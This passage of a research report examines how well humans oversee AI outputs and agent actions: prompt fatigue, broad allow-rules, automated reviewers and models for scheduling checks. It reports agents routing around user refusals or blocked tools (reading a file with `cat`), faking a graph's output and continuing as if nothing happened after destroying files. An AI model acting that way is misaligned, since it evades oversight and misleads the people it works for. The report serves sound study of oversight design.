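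Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own information.

Better AI may also make each check less effective. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors are especially likely to miss rare targets, so d may fall along with p. In the earlier example, an error rate of 0.5% gave the organisation a return of 2.1 minutes on a two-minute check. If reviewers who seldom see an error find only 50% of them instead of 70%, the return drops to 1.5 minutes and the check is no longer worth the time for anyone. The total number of errors may still rise even as the error rate falls. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that receives three times as many applications because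 of AI and halves its error rate through better screening. The agency makes 50% more harmful approvals than before.

### How long use changes the reviewer

The example so far treats the reviewer's ability as fixed. Over months of use, d may fall because the reviewer forgets how to do the work, and c may rise because the reviewer has lost track of the work and has to reconstruct what the AI did.

One student whom Viana and colleagues interviewed had used ChatGPT to write statistical code in the programming language R. After delegating this work for some time, the student had forgotten how to set up a data frame, R's basic table for data. The student then spent two hours trying to get the LLM to carry out a more complicated operation without understanding it well enough to describe it. Learning the operation from documentation and videos took 30 minutes. Soon afterwards, a graph did not change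 when the data changed. The LLM had inserted a function that produced the result the student wanted to see, and the student had accepted the code without noticing.

Twenty of the 36 students reported some loss of thinking ability or skill. The researchers did not test their skills, so this is evidence of what the students noticed about themselves, and such losses are hard to notice until the tool fails. At least one student, a non-native English speaker, described the opposite, relying on the LLM less as their English improved.

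Losing familiarity with a piece of work is different from losing a skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which software developers became "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to fix even simple problems. Someone who wrote a program last week remembers why each part is there, while an equally good programmer who only approved it may have to work that out from scratch. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that beginners who delegate a task from the start may never learn the skills they need to check it.

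Suppose that after a year the reviewer in the example finds 50% of errors instead of 70% and takes four minutes per check instead of two. At an error rate of 2%, each check still saves the organisation an average of six minutes, so it is worth making. But the net gain has fallen from 6.4 minutes to 2, and the reviewer now spends four minutes to save themselves 0.6 minutes.

Practice can also make reviewers quicker without making them worse. Dell'Acqua's recruiters spent less time on each application in the second half of the scored task, and the effect of each AI system on their accuracy barely changed. But this was within a single hour, which is too short to show whether skills fade.

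### Whether skipping is a fault

It seems unfair to blame someone for skipping a check if skipping it is rational. This objection is often right when people use an LLM for their own purposes. Checking a film recommendation, for example, isn't worth the effort.

People may check too little when someone else bears most of the loss from a mistake. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and check the result, or give it to an AI and not check. The worker cares less about success than the employer does and bears more of the effort. The workers in the model are unbiased and know exactly how good the AI is, but some still check less than the employer would want.

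In the model, a better AI can also make the finished work worse. In the paper's numerical example, the difference between success and failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the institution, and the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand. Suppose the task takes two points of effort by hand, and the worker is too poor at spotting AI errors for checking to be worthwhile. If the AI succeeds 50% of the time, handing over the task saves the worker two points but loses 0.25 × 14 = 3.5, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 65%, the loss falls to 1.4 points and the worker hands everything over. The success rate of the finished work then drops from 75% to 65%, even though the AI has improved. The drop is abrupt because a small improvement in the AI is enough to make the worker switch.

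An employer could try to close the gap with money. Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When better AI makes oversight harder* summarises research by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. The earlier example suggests why. Suppose the employer sees only whether the final output is right and pays a bonus when it is. At an error rate of 2%, a check raises the chance of a right output by 1.4 percentage points, so the bonus for each correct output must equal about 143 minutes' pay to make two minutes of checking worthwhile. At an error rate of 0.5%, it must equal about 571 minutes' pay. The reviewer would receive nearly all of these bonuses without checking, because the AI is nearly always right.

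A bonus worth 143 minutes' pay for each error caught would be much cheaper, averaging two minutes' pay per check. Huang and colleagues propose rewarding the checking itself where an employer can observe it, and in their model this makes workers check more. But the employer may see only that a document was opened or a box was ticked, and the operators Bainbridge describes wrote down readings without noticing what they were. There is little direct evidence on which rewards work, and *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) describes the role of incentives in human-AI collaboration as "largely unexplored".

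Explaining why someone skipped a check does not always excuse skipping it. A lawyer who signs a brief has told the court that its citations are real, and the court and the client rely on that. A lawyer who skips the check may have judged correctly that the effort outweighed the personal benefit, and still have broken a duty. An employer who assigns 200 checks a day without allowing time for them also bears responsibility, since discipline or training would not give reviewers the time they need.

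A reviewer may also miscalculate whether checking is worth the effort, because the answer depends on an error rate that the reviewer rarely knows. Lijo calculates that someone would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.85%. Few people have done that before they stop checking.

Underestimating the AI's error rate also loses more time than overestimating it. In Lijo's example, with a high enough true error rate, a worker who believes the AI is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of working time per task, but loses 33.5 minutes per task once the effect of the extra missed errors is included. Distrusting the AI by the same factor would lose about seven minutes per task.

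## Asking yes or no before each action

Answering a permission prompt takes only about a second, but a user who wants to give a considered answer must first work out what the command will do. That can take minutes, and the agent waits in the meantime.

### What a prompt shows and what the answer depends on

According to Wang and colleagues, ChatGPT Actions and the default setting of the agent Manus ask whether to allow an action without giving any context. Most approval prompts in commercial products show the raw command, the line of text that the computer would run.

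*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reproduces an approval prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which a user had asked to replace the word "hello" with "replaced" in one file. The prompt showed a one-line script that checked whether the file existed, printed an error message if it did not, made the replacement and searched the file for both words. Only `sed -i 's/hello/replaced/g' ../foo` changes the file. A programmer can pick this out, but many other users cannot. The prompt also offered an option to approve the command and stop asking about `sed -i`, which edits files in place. Choosing that option for a one-word edit also approves later `sed -i` edits to other files.

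To answer well, the user needs to know what the command will read or change, whether the task requires it and whether its effects can be undone. The user often can't tell any of this from the text of the command, as the `python3 setup.py` request in the first section showed. Even `cargo build`, the usual command for building a program in the Rust language, can read the user's SSH key, a secret file that gives access to other computers, if the project relies on a malicious package.

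A small detail can also make a command far more destructive. In one of the reports that *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* analysed, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line treats `~` as shorthand for the user's home directory unless it is marked as literal text, so the agent deleted the home directory. Users can't protect themselves by memorising a few dangerous words, either. Someone who has learned to look out for `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, may not recognise `find -delete` or Python's `os.remove`, which also delete them.

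### Warnings before agents

Computer security researchers studied prompts like these long before agents existed. Early Android phones listed everything an app could access just before the user installed it, and the user could accept the whole list or cancel. *Android Permissions* (Felt, Ha and colleagues, 2012) reports two studies from 2011, an online survey of 308 Android users and a laboratory study of 25 others. In both groups, 17% paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 42% of the laboratory participants did not know the permissions existed.

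Many users also misunderstood the permissions. The survey asked three questions about what particular permissions allowed, such as whether an app that may read the calendar may also change it, and only 3% of respondents answered all three correctly. Still, a minority used the lists as Google intended. A fifth of the laboratory participants could describe in detail an occasion when permissions had led them to cancel an installation.

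People also bring habits from one kind of dialog to another. *Trained to accept?* (Böhme and Köpsell, 2010) tested versions of a consent dialog on 80,000 users of an online privacy tool. The more the dialog resembled a software licence agreement, the more readily users accepted it without reading, apparently because they were used to agreeing to licences in order to continue.

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. According to Vance, Jenkins and colleagues in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), the brain forms a model of a warning the first time it appears and unconsciously compares later warnings with it. If a new warning looks similar, the person relies on the model and pays less attention to the warning itself. Habituation differs from saving effort because it can happen without anyone deciding that the warning isn't worth reading.

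Vance and colleagues tested the effect outside the laboratory. Over 15 weekdays, students chose, installed and ranked three apps a day from an app store that the researchers had secretly built. Before each installation, the store listed the permissions the app requested. The researchers had told the students to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record audio at any time or sell their browsing data. The students had passed a quiz on these rules and knew they could lose course credit for reviewing too many such apps.

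The 102 students in the analysis saw fewer than five warnings a day on average, about a third of them for risky apps. They rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start and 64% after three weeks. Among students whose warning always looked the same, the rate fell to 55%, compared with 76% among those whose warning kept changing. Boredom with the study cannot easily explain that gap, since both groups did the same tasks for the same three weeks.

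Faster repetition can have a stronger effect. Vance and colleagues describe a 2013 experiment in which people dismissed a rapid series of dialogs before the message changed. Only 14% noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the dialog more often cut the share who noticed by two-thirds.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

An August 2026 experiment by Anthropic tested the same weakness with a coding agent. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they believed was a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the study and answered its permission prompts. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded the tester's answer. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour.

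Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command (95% confidence interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). Given the same commands, Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937, or 89%. The published totals are enough to calculate how often the two agreed.

| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
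| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers added very little to the automated reviewer. Requiring both to approve a command before it could run would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated reviewer alone, raising the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers refused only 5.2% of the commands that the automated reviewer allowed, where a refusal would have made a difference, compared with 14.6% of those it blocked.

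Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session refused it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes this kind of decline to approval fatigue, which its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as people ceasing to pay close attention to what they approve. The automated reviewer's catch rate did not change with session length.

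The decline is less certain than the overall catch rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic does not say in its article whether it randomly assigned the command's position. If it didn't, the group that saw it late might include more people who approve everything unread, since those people get through prompts fastest. Vance and colleagues avoided this problem by following the same students for three weeks.

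Fatigue during the session also cannot explain most of the misses, since about 83% of testers approved the command even early on. The students in the app-store experiment, by contrast, began by rejecting 87% of risky apps. They had a short, plainly worded list of things to refuse and took a quiz on it. The testers had to recognise a dangerous command without being told to look for one, and they may also have brought the habit of approving from earlier work with agents.

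Developers working on their own projects might do better or worse than the testers. The testers had almost nothing to lose from a missed error because the files were not theirs, while a developer whose own work is at risk has more reason to read. But people often take more care when they know someone is evaluating them, and developers at work may be in more of a hurry.

Anthropic did not report how often the testers refused safe commands, and a tester who refused everything would have counted as a success. However, the testers refused the planted command much more often than Claude Code users refuse prompts in normal use, which is 3% of the time. This suggests that some testers were reading the commands, although the two groups differ in many other ways.

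The company was also testing its own product to support a decision to make it the default. The article does not quote the planted commands, so outsiders cannot easily judge how obvious the danger was. In a blog post the next day, the programmer Simon Willison accepted that constant requests for approval do not produce safe behaviour, but pointed out that the automated reviewer still missed 11% of the commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on malicious instructions hidden in files and web pages. One of his examples was a project whose instructions tell the agent to fetch some files with a package that secretly steals data. That command is hard for either software or a person to distinguish from a routine one.

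The experiment also does not show that the automated reviewer is better than a careful person. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that letting it decide is arguably a step backwards for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems a business runs on. That advice assumes people will read those requests much more carefully than the testers did.

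### When people can understand the question

People caught more in an experiment with plainer prompts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, a trip to the airport and the tasks that followed. In one version of the study, 34 participants had to approve or refuse each of 18 actions. Each prompt described the action in ordinary words and included the recipient, the data or the amount of money.

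Eleven of the 18 actions were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond what the user had requested. Participants approved 94.1% of the necessary actions and refused 59.6% of the unrequested ones. They spent an average of 142 seconds on all 18 decisions, or about eight seconds each.

Participants' answers varied with the action. Seven of the 34 let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, 12 let it permanently delete an old timesheet, and 30 let it call the airport to confirm the flight. Many may have welcomed the call even though nobody had asked for it. Excluding the call, participants refused about 68% of the unrequested actions.

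This does not prove that plain wording makes people four or five times as vigilant. Participants should have refused more than a third of Yan's prompts, which often reminded them to pay attention, and the session ended after 18 prompts. In Anthropic's experiment, the planted command was one exception among many routine requests. Real agents also make mostly routine requests, but their users can rarely be as sure as Yan's participants were about what an action will do.

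### Why a 97% approval rate proves little

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic sees as a sign of habitual clicking. The company also acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands. If so, even a perfect reviewer would approve nearly all of them.

The approval rate depends on the share of commands that are harmful, written h here, and on the two measures from the first section:

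approval rate = 1 − (h × catch rate + (1 − h) × false rejection rate)

Suppose one command in 1,000 is harmful and users refuse 2.9% of the safe ones. They approve 97.0% of all prompts if they catch every harmful command and 97.1% if they catch none. That difference, one approval in 1,000 prompts, is far too small to notice in usage statistics.

An automated reviewer can approve a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do and still catch most dangerous actions, so approval rate alone is a poor measure of how careful a reviewer is. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated reviewer. In an illustrative sample from the company's own use, it approved 713 of 720 requests, or 99%. It also refused 90.3% of the artificial test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions.

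For the same reason, a change in the approval rate is hard to interpret. Anthropic's earlier article gave a rate of 93%. Since then, users may have become less attentive, the agent may have become better at avoiding actions that people would refuse, or the mix of users and requests may have changed.

The 39% rejection rate for plans is more informative, because it shows that Claude Code users do object when they have something they can judge. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents about why they intervene. The most common reason, given by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. A wrong or overcomplicated approach was cited by 54%, and a risky or destructive command by only 34%.

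Users can often spot a misunderstanding in a plan before the work begins, but rarely in a single command. Plans also appear less often than commands and give users more room to express preferences, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the gap between 39% and 3% comes from attention.

### Clicking through and switching off

A user who finds the prompts tiresome can approve them without reading them or stop them from appearing. In Claude Code, for example, an allow-rule lets any command that matches a pattern run without a prompt, and the `bypassPermissions` setting removes the prompts altogether.

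By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written an allow-rule for shell commands, the text commands that agents use to run programs and manage files. Anthropic reports that 5% allow every shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts with the name of an interpreter, such as `python`. An interpreter runs whatever program it receives, including one that deletes files or sends them elsewhere, so such a rule removes nearly all the protection. Anthropic's wording leaves slightly unclear whether these are shares of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are shares of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one.

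The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. 62% of users had used the bypass setting or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the prompts already off. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of users at OpenAI allowed every command that began with `python`. One person's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

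People who approve prompts without reading them often also turn the prompts off. In the screening questions for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), a study of 16 people, only three reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" simply to dismiss them. In the standard design that the study tested, choosing "Always Allow" gave the agent lasting, unrestricted use of the tool.

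The formula from the first section combines the two failures. If prompts appear in 75% of sessions and people catch 13.6% of the dangerous commands they see, the prompts stop 0.75 × 13.6% = 10.2% of dangerous commands overall. This is only an illustration, because it applies the testers' catch rate to real users. It also leaves out allow-rules and people who turn the prompts off partway through a session, both of which would lower the result.

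A designer who tries to fix one failure can make the other worse. Prompting for more kinds of action gives attentive users more chances to catch a problem, but it also gets everyone more used to clicking through without reading and gives them more reason to turn the prompts off. Removing the "don't ask again" button would keep the prompts appearing, but a user who pressed it just to get past them is unlikely to start reading them.

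### When agents damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* includes reports of both failures leading to damage. Its 290 reports cover February 2024 to March 2026 and come from software bug trackers, forums, social media, blogs and a public database of security flaws. Of these, 158 described confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated a possible attack and 83 described a weakness that had not yet caused harm.

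In one report, a user of the coding agent Cursor turned off its deletion protection so that it could delete duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90% of the project. The user had a sensible reason to let the agent delete duplicates, but no convenient way to allow only that.

A sandbox, which confines an agent's commands to certain files and resources, can produce the same result. When it blocks legitimate work, such as running a program's tests, the agent's software asks the user for permission to run the command outside it. According to the researchers, repeated requests lead users to disable the sandbox entirely.

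Automatic approval played a part in about 28% of the reports, and a quarter of Claude Code sessions start with the prompts off. If a similar share of all agent sessions ran without prompts, we would expect a figure of roughly 28% even if the prompts made no difference. The comparison is rough because the reports cover 13 products over two years, and people may use automatic approval for longer or riskier jobs.

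The reports show why it matters to catch an error before the command runs. In cases where the researchers could tell when users noticed the harm, 83% noticed immediately, but often that was too late. Among cases with known outcomes, 40% involved files or secrets that nobody could fully recover, and another 29% took substantial effort to repair. In 68% of the cases where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

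### What developers say about their own approvals

*Let the Agent Do It?* reports on interviews with 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and a later survey of 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and many evidently treat some requests differently from others, since 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges.

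A third also said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but "stopped caring" after seeing many similar requests. Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster. These accounts fit both habituation and effort saving, and the same person may experience both.

Like the self-reports in the previous section, these answers probably make reviewers sound more careful than they are. The researchers suspect that more reviewers have become less careful than admit it. Recruiting through professional contacts and online communities may also have attracted people with unusually strong views on permissions.

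In Wu and colleagues' survey of developers, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Fewer said this about access to the internet or outside services (36%) or about reading passwords and other sensitive files (21%), so people do pay more attention to what seems dangerous. But developers who carefully reviewed agents' code were not clearly more careful about agents' actions. Among those who reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

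This gap matters because reading the finished code cannot replace reading the approval prompts. If an agent copies a password to an outside server while fixing a bug, the corrected program may contain no trace of the copying.

Developers who knew about the danger were not more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This adjustment matters because heavy users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. The survey cannot show that knowledge makes people careless, but it suggests that another warning about the risks of agents would change little by itself.

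### What happens after a refusal

Even a user who reads the prompt and refuses a dangerous command may not prevent the harm. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was using Codex to find a bug and refused several of its requests. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee believed the agent had found a way around the refusals and could not tell whether its new approach complied with them.

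Agents are designed to look for alternatives when a command is blocked, and the alternative is often safer. But a refusal applies only to one command, even if the user objected to its purpose. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* describes agents that could not read a file with their built-in tool and then read it with the shell command `cat`. A user who refuses to let an agent open a file of passwords might mean "find another way to read it" or "do this without my passwords". The usual prompt has one "no" for both, so *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separate ways to reject a single action and to rule out an entire approach.

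## Deciding how many checks to ask for and when

A coding agent usually asks for permission before running certain kinds of commands, so the number of prompts depends on how many of those commands the job needs. A designer could instead work out how many checks are worth a person's time. Two mathematical models from 2026 do this for different situations. In one, a person questions an LLM about a single answer until there is enough evidence to accept it. In the other, a person supervises an agent through a long task, and the designer must decide when the agent should stop for review.

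### How many checks a single answer needs

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) borrows an idea from theoretical computer science, the interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that may be lying. The verifier could not have produced the prover's argument but can test parts of it. In the paper, the prover is an LLM and the verifier is a person with limited time.

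The running example is a conference timetable that, according to an LLM, has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement the timetable must meet, such as that a speaker's two sessions do not overlap. The organiser then picks one at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries and compares them with the original records. If the check fails, the organiser rejects the timetable. If it passes, the organiser picks another requirement and repeats the process, accepting the timetable once enough checks have passed or rejecting it if time runs out first.

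Three numbers describe each check:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes when the person does the check correctly. It is above zero because the check may look at a part of the answer that happens to be right.
- c is the lowest chance that the person does the check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest LLM supplies what the person needs to complete the check.

In the worst case, a false claim passes every check that the person gets wrong. The chance that it passes one check is then at most

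r = 1 − c(1 − q)

Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees. If the claim is false, the chance that the person ever accepts it is at most a chosen limit δ, however cleverly the LLM answers. For this to hold, the person must keep a running score that starts at 1, multiply it by 1/r after every pass, and accept only when it reaches 1/δ. If the claim is true and the LLM is honest, the chance of acceptance is at least a × c multiplied together over all the checks needed. When the rates are the same for every check, n checks give

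chance of accepting a false claim ≤ rⁿ

chance of accepting a true claim ≥ (a × c)ⁿ

The score works like a gambler's money in a fair game. Suppose a false claim passes each check with probability 0.4. A gambler starts with one coin and bets everything on the claim passing each check. A pass multiplies the money by 1/0.4 = 2.5, and a failure loses it all. The bet is fair because a 40% chance of 2.5 coins is worth one coin on average. In a fair game, someone who starts with one coin has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. So a reviewer who accepts a claim only when its score reaches 20 accepts at most 5% of false claims, even if they choose each question based on earlier answers.

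Suppose the designer wants to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 85% of true ones. The table uses r = 0.4 and two values for the chance that a true claim passes a check.

| Checks | False claims accepted (r = 0.4) | True claims accepted (0.97 per check) | True claims accepted (0.95 per check) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40.0% | 97.0% | 95.0% |
| 2 | 16.0% | 94.1% | 90.3% |
| 3 | 6.4% | 91.3% | 85.7% |
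| 4 | 2.6% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| 5 | 1.0% | 85.9% | 77.4% |
| 6 | 0.4% | 83.3% | 73.5% |

The limit on false claims requires at least four checks. When c is 0.97 per check, the target for true claims allows at most five, so the designer can ask for four or five. If fatigue lowers c to 0.95, the target for true claims allows at most three, and no number of checks meets both requirements. Fatigue also makes false claims slightly more likely to pass, since c appears in both guarantees.

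Giving the reviewer more time doesn't remove the lower limit on the number of checks. In one of Zhang and colleagues' numerical examples, the reviewer divides a fixed amount of effort equally among the checks. Increasing that effort ninefold raises the longest workable review from four checks to ten, but the shortest stays at two.

The conflict between the targets comes partly from the rule that a single failure ends the review. Suppose the reviewer repeats a failed check once and rejects the claim only if it fails again. If the reviewer makes a mistake on 5% of checks, independently each time, a true claim fails both attempts at a check 0.25% of the time. Four checks then accept 99% of true claims and fewer than 4% of false ones. Zhang and colleagues' protocol does not include this variation, and it would help much less if the reviewer made the same mistake twice, for instance because the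 records were confusing.

### Why an average catch rate is not enough

Whether people can perform such checks reliably is untested, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The values of c in their examples are assumptions.

A catch rate from an experiment may not fill the gap, because the formula needs a rate that still holds after the reviewer has missed the error several times. With the 13.6% that Anthropic measured for dangerous commands, the formula gives 21 looks at each command to bring missed errors below 5%, but even 21 might not be enough. Suppose half of all reviewers always notice a certain error and the other half never do. The average catch rate is 50%, so ten independent checks should miss the error about once in 1,000 times, but ten checks by the same person would miss it half the time.

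Reliability can also change during a review. *First Come First Served* (2022) reports an experiment in which 106 people reviewed a code change with defects in two files. For one type of defect, the odds of finding it were 64% lower when its file came last instead of first. If 60% of reviewers found it when its file came first, about 35% would find it when its file came last. The position of the other defect's file made no difference, so the decline depends on what the reviewer is looking for.

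Asking more questions may not help a reviewer when the material is too difficult for them. Zhang and colleagues examined conversations in which one LLM questioned another about its answers, with no human involved. On a set of difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 15% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, and 67% of its right ones. On the harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones. These conversations did not follow the protocol's scoring rule and are weak evidence about human error rates. However, they illustrate a limit of the formula, since repeating a check helps only if right answers pass it more often than wrong ones.

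### One large check or several small ones

Checking a whole answer at once can be less safe than doing several small checks that sample parts of it. If the person makes a mistake in the one large check, no other check can keep a wrong answer from being accepted. With several small checks, a later one can catch what an earlier one missed.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with matrices, which are tables of numbers. Suppose an LLM multiplies two 20-by-20 matrices and a person wants to check the answer. The person can redo the whole multiplication or use a shortcut called Freivalds' check, which takes far less arithmetic. It applies both the original matrices and the LLM's answer to a random column of zeros and ones, then compares the results. If the answer is wrong, a correctly performed check exposes the error at least half the time.

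The targets are to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. The total effort available is the same for both methods.

| Method | False claims accepted, at most | True claims accepted, at least | Meets both targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One full multiplication | 6.2% | 93.8% | No |
| Five small checks | 3.3% | 91.1% | Yes |

Five is the only number of small checks that works here. Four could let through 6.5% of false claims, and with six the guarantee for true claims falls below 90%. Because a true claim has to pass all five, the person must do each small check correctly about 98.9% of the time, compared with 95% for the full multiplication.

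Splitting a check is therefore worthwhile only if it makes each part much easier. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the full multiplication puts a mental load of 0.20 on the reviewer, and each small check between 0.010 and 0.014, on their own scale. When they halved the load of the full multiplication, it also met both targets, accepting at most 3.4% of false claims and at least 96.6% of true ones.

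Small checks also need a good chance of covering the error. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a ten-session timetable has 100 requirements, with one availability check for each session and a room check and a speaker check for each of the 45 pairs of sessions. If only one requirement fails, a random check has a 1% chance of selecting it. A reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly would need 332 random checks to reduce the chance of accepting the faulty timetable to 5%. Checking all 100 requirements once would be quicker, and ordinary software can compare session times.

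Spot checks work better when errors are widespread. If each faulty timetable broke 30 of the 100 requirements and the reviewer made a mistake on one check in 100, nine random checks would accept about 4% of faulty timetables and about 91% of sound ones.

Many LLM answers have no complete list of requirements to sample from, and checking a sample of their statements won't reveal an omission. Arguments are also hard to divide into parts that can be checked separately. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their assessments of individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable.

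### When to check during a long task

When an agent does a task in several steps, the timing of checks matters because a mistake in one step can spoil everything after it. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, first watched eight people use agents for jobs such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven disliked checking only at the end, but one participant said they would rather do the work themselves than check every step.

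When something went wrong, participants usually confirmed whether the result was right, went through the steps from the beginning to diagnose the error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while the agent redid the work from that point. Zhou and colleagues turned this sequence into a formula for a task's expected completion time.

Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. Let V[x] be the lowest expected time needed to finish once step x is verified. It is zero when the user has verified the last step. The expected time is then

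T[i, j] = time to confirm step j
+ P(steps i+1 to j are all right) × V[j]
+ the sum, over each step m from i+1 to j, of P(the first error is at m) × (time to diagnose steps i+1 to m + time to correct m + time to redo steps m to j + V[m−1])

If the result at step j is right, the user carries on from there. If it is wrong, the user finds the first bad step, m, and the agent resumes from the last good step, m−1. The redone steps can fail at the same rate as before. A computer calculates these values backwards from the end of the task and picks the next check that gives the lowest total.

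A two-step task is small enough to work out by hand. Let confirming, diagnosing and redoing each take one unit of time per step, and let p be the chance that the agent gets a step right. We can leave out correction time, since it doesn't affect which schedule is best. Every error needs correcting no matter when the user finds it.

Start with a user who has verified step 1 and has only step 2 left. The user spends one unit confirming. If step 2 is wrong, diagnosing and redoing it takes two more units, and the user is back where they started:

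V[1] = 1 + (1 − p)(2 + V[1])

At p = 0.9, this gives V[1] = 1.2 ÷ 0.9 = 1.33. Checking after each step takes two of these cycles, or 2.67 units.

A user who checks only at the end also spends one unit confirming. There is a 10% chance that step 1 was wrong, which costs one unit to diagnose and two to redo before starting over. There is a 9% chance that step 1 was right and step 2 wrong, which costs two units to diagnose, one to redo and then V[1]. So

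T = 1 + 0.1(3 + T) + 0.09(3 + 1.33)

and T = 1.69 ÷ 0.9 = 1.88 units. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

| Accuracy per step | Check only at the end | Check after each step |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.08 | 2.06 |
| 90% | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| 70% | 4.30 | 4.57 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 |

The two schedules take the same time when p is about 62%. Below that, errors are so common that finding them early saves more time than the extra check takes. The 8.50 figure assumes that the user keeps checking only at the end, even after an error. The full formula accounts for switching to the faster schedule, which lowers the figure to 8.25 but doesn't change which schedule is faster.

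Early checks are worthwhile at much higher accuracies in longer tasks than in short ones, because there are more chances to go wrong and more work to redo. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule for a 16-step task in which confirming takes ten seconds, diagnosing takes three seconds per step and redoing takes ten seconds per step. At a per-step accuracy of 70% or less, the user should check after nearly every step. The best number of checks falls quickly above 80%, and at 99% a single check at the end is best, even though about 15% of runs still contain an error.

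The best schedule can have unevenly spaced checks. When Zhou and colleagues made steps 6 to 9 less reliable than the others, the best schedule had more checks there. When they made later confirmations slower, the later checks in the best schedule were further apart.

### What happened when people tried it

Zhou and colleagues tested their schedule with 48 people from a university community. Each participant supervised simulated agents that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played the cooking game *Overcooked*. Participants did each kind of task twice, once with checks along the way and once with a check only at the end. The simulation fixed how long each step took and where the error occurred, so both schedules were tested on the same problem.

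Average completion time fell 13.54%, from 264.7 seconds to 228.9. It fell 17.4% for shopping, 15.6% for *Overcooked* and 7.5% for image editing. Of the 48 participants, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred the check at the end.

Intermediate checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased completion time by 4.5% when the error came late. Each confirmation took 38% less time on average, since the user had fewer steps to think about. This fits Zhang and colleagues' idea that smaller checks can be easier, although Zhou and colleagues measured how quickly users completed the checks, not how accurately.

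Users would probably save less than 13.54% in everyday work, because every run in the comparison contained an error. In an error-free run, intermediate checks only add time. Each participant also did one error-free run, but with only one of the two schedules. At the accuracies Zhou and colleagues used to set the schedule, about a third of runs would have no error, and a more reliable agent would produce many more error-free runs.

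The agent's own work took up 78% of the time in the experiment. Someone who does another job while the agent runs would lose less by waiting for it to redo a step, but might lose more from an interruption. The formula has no separate term for breaking off other work and getting back to it.

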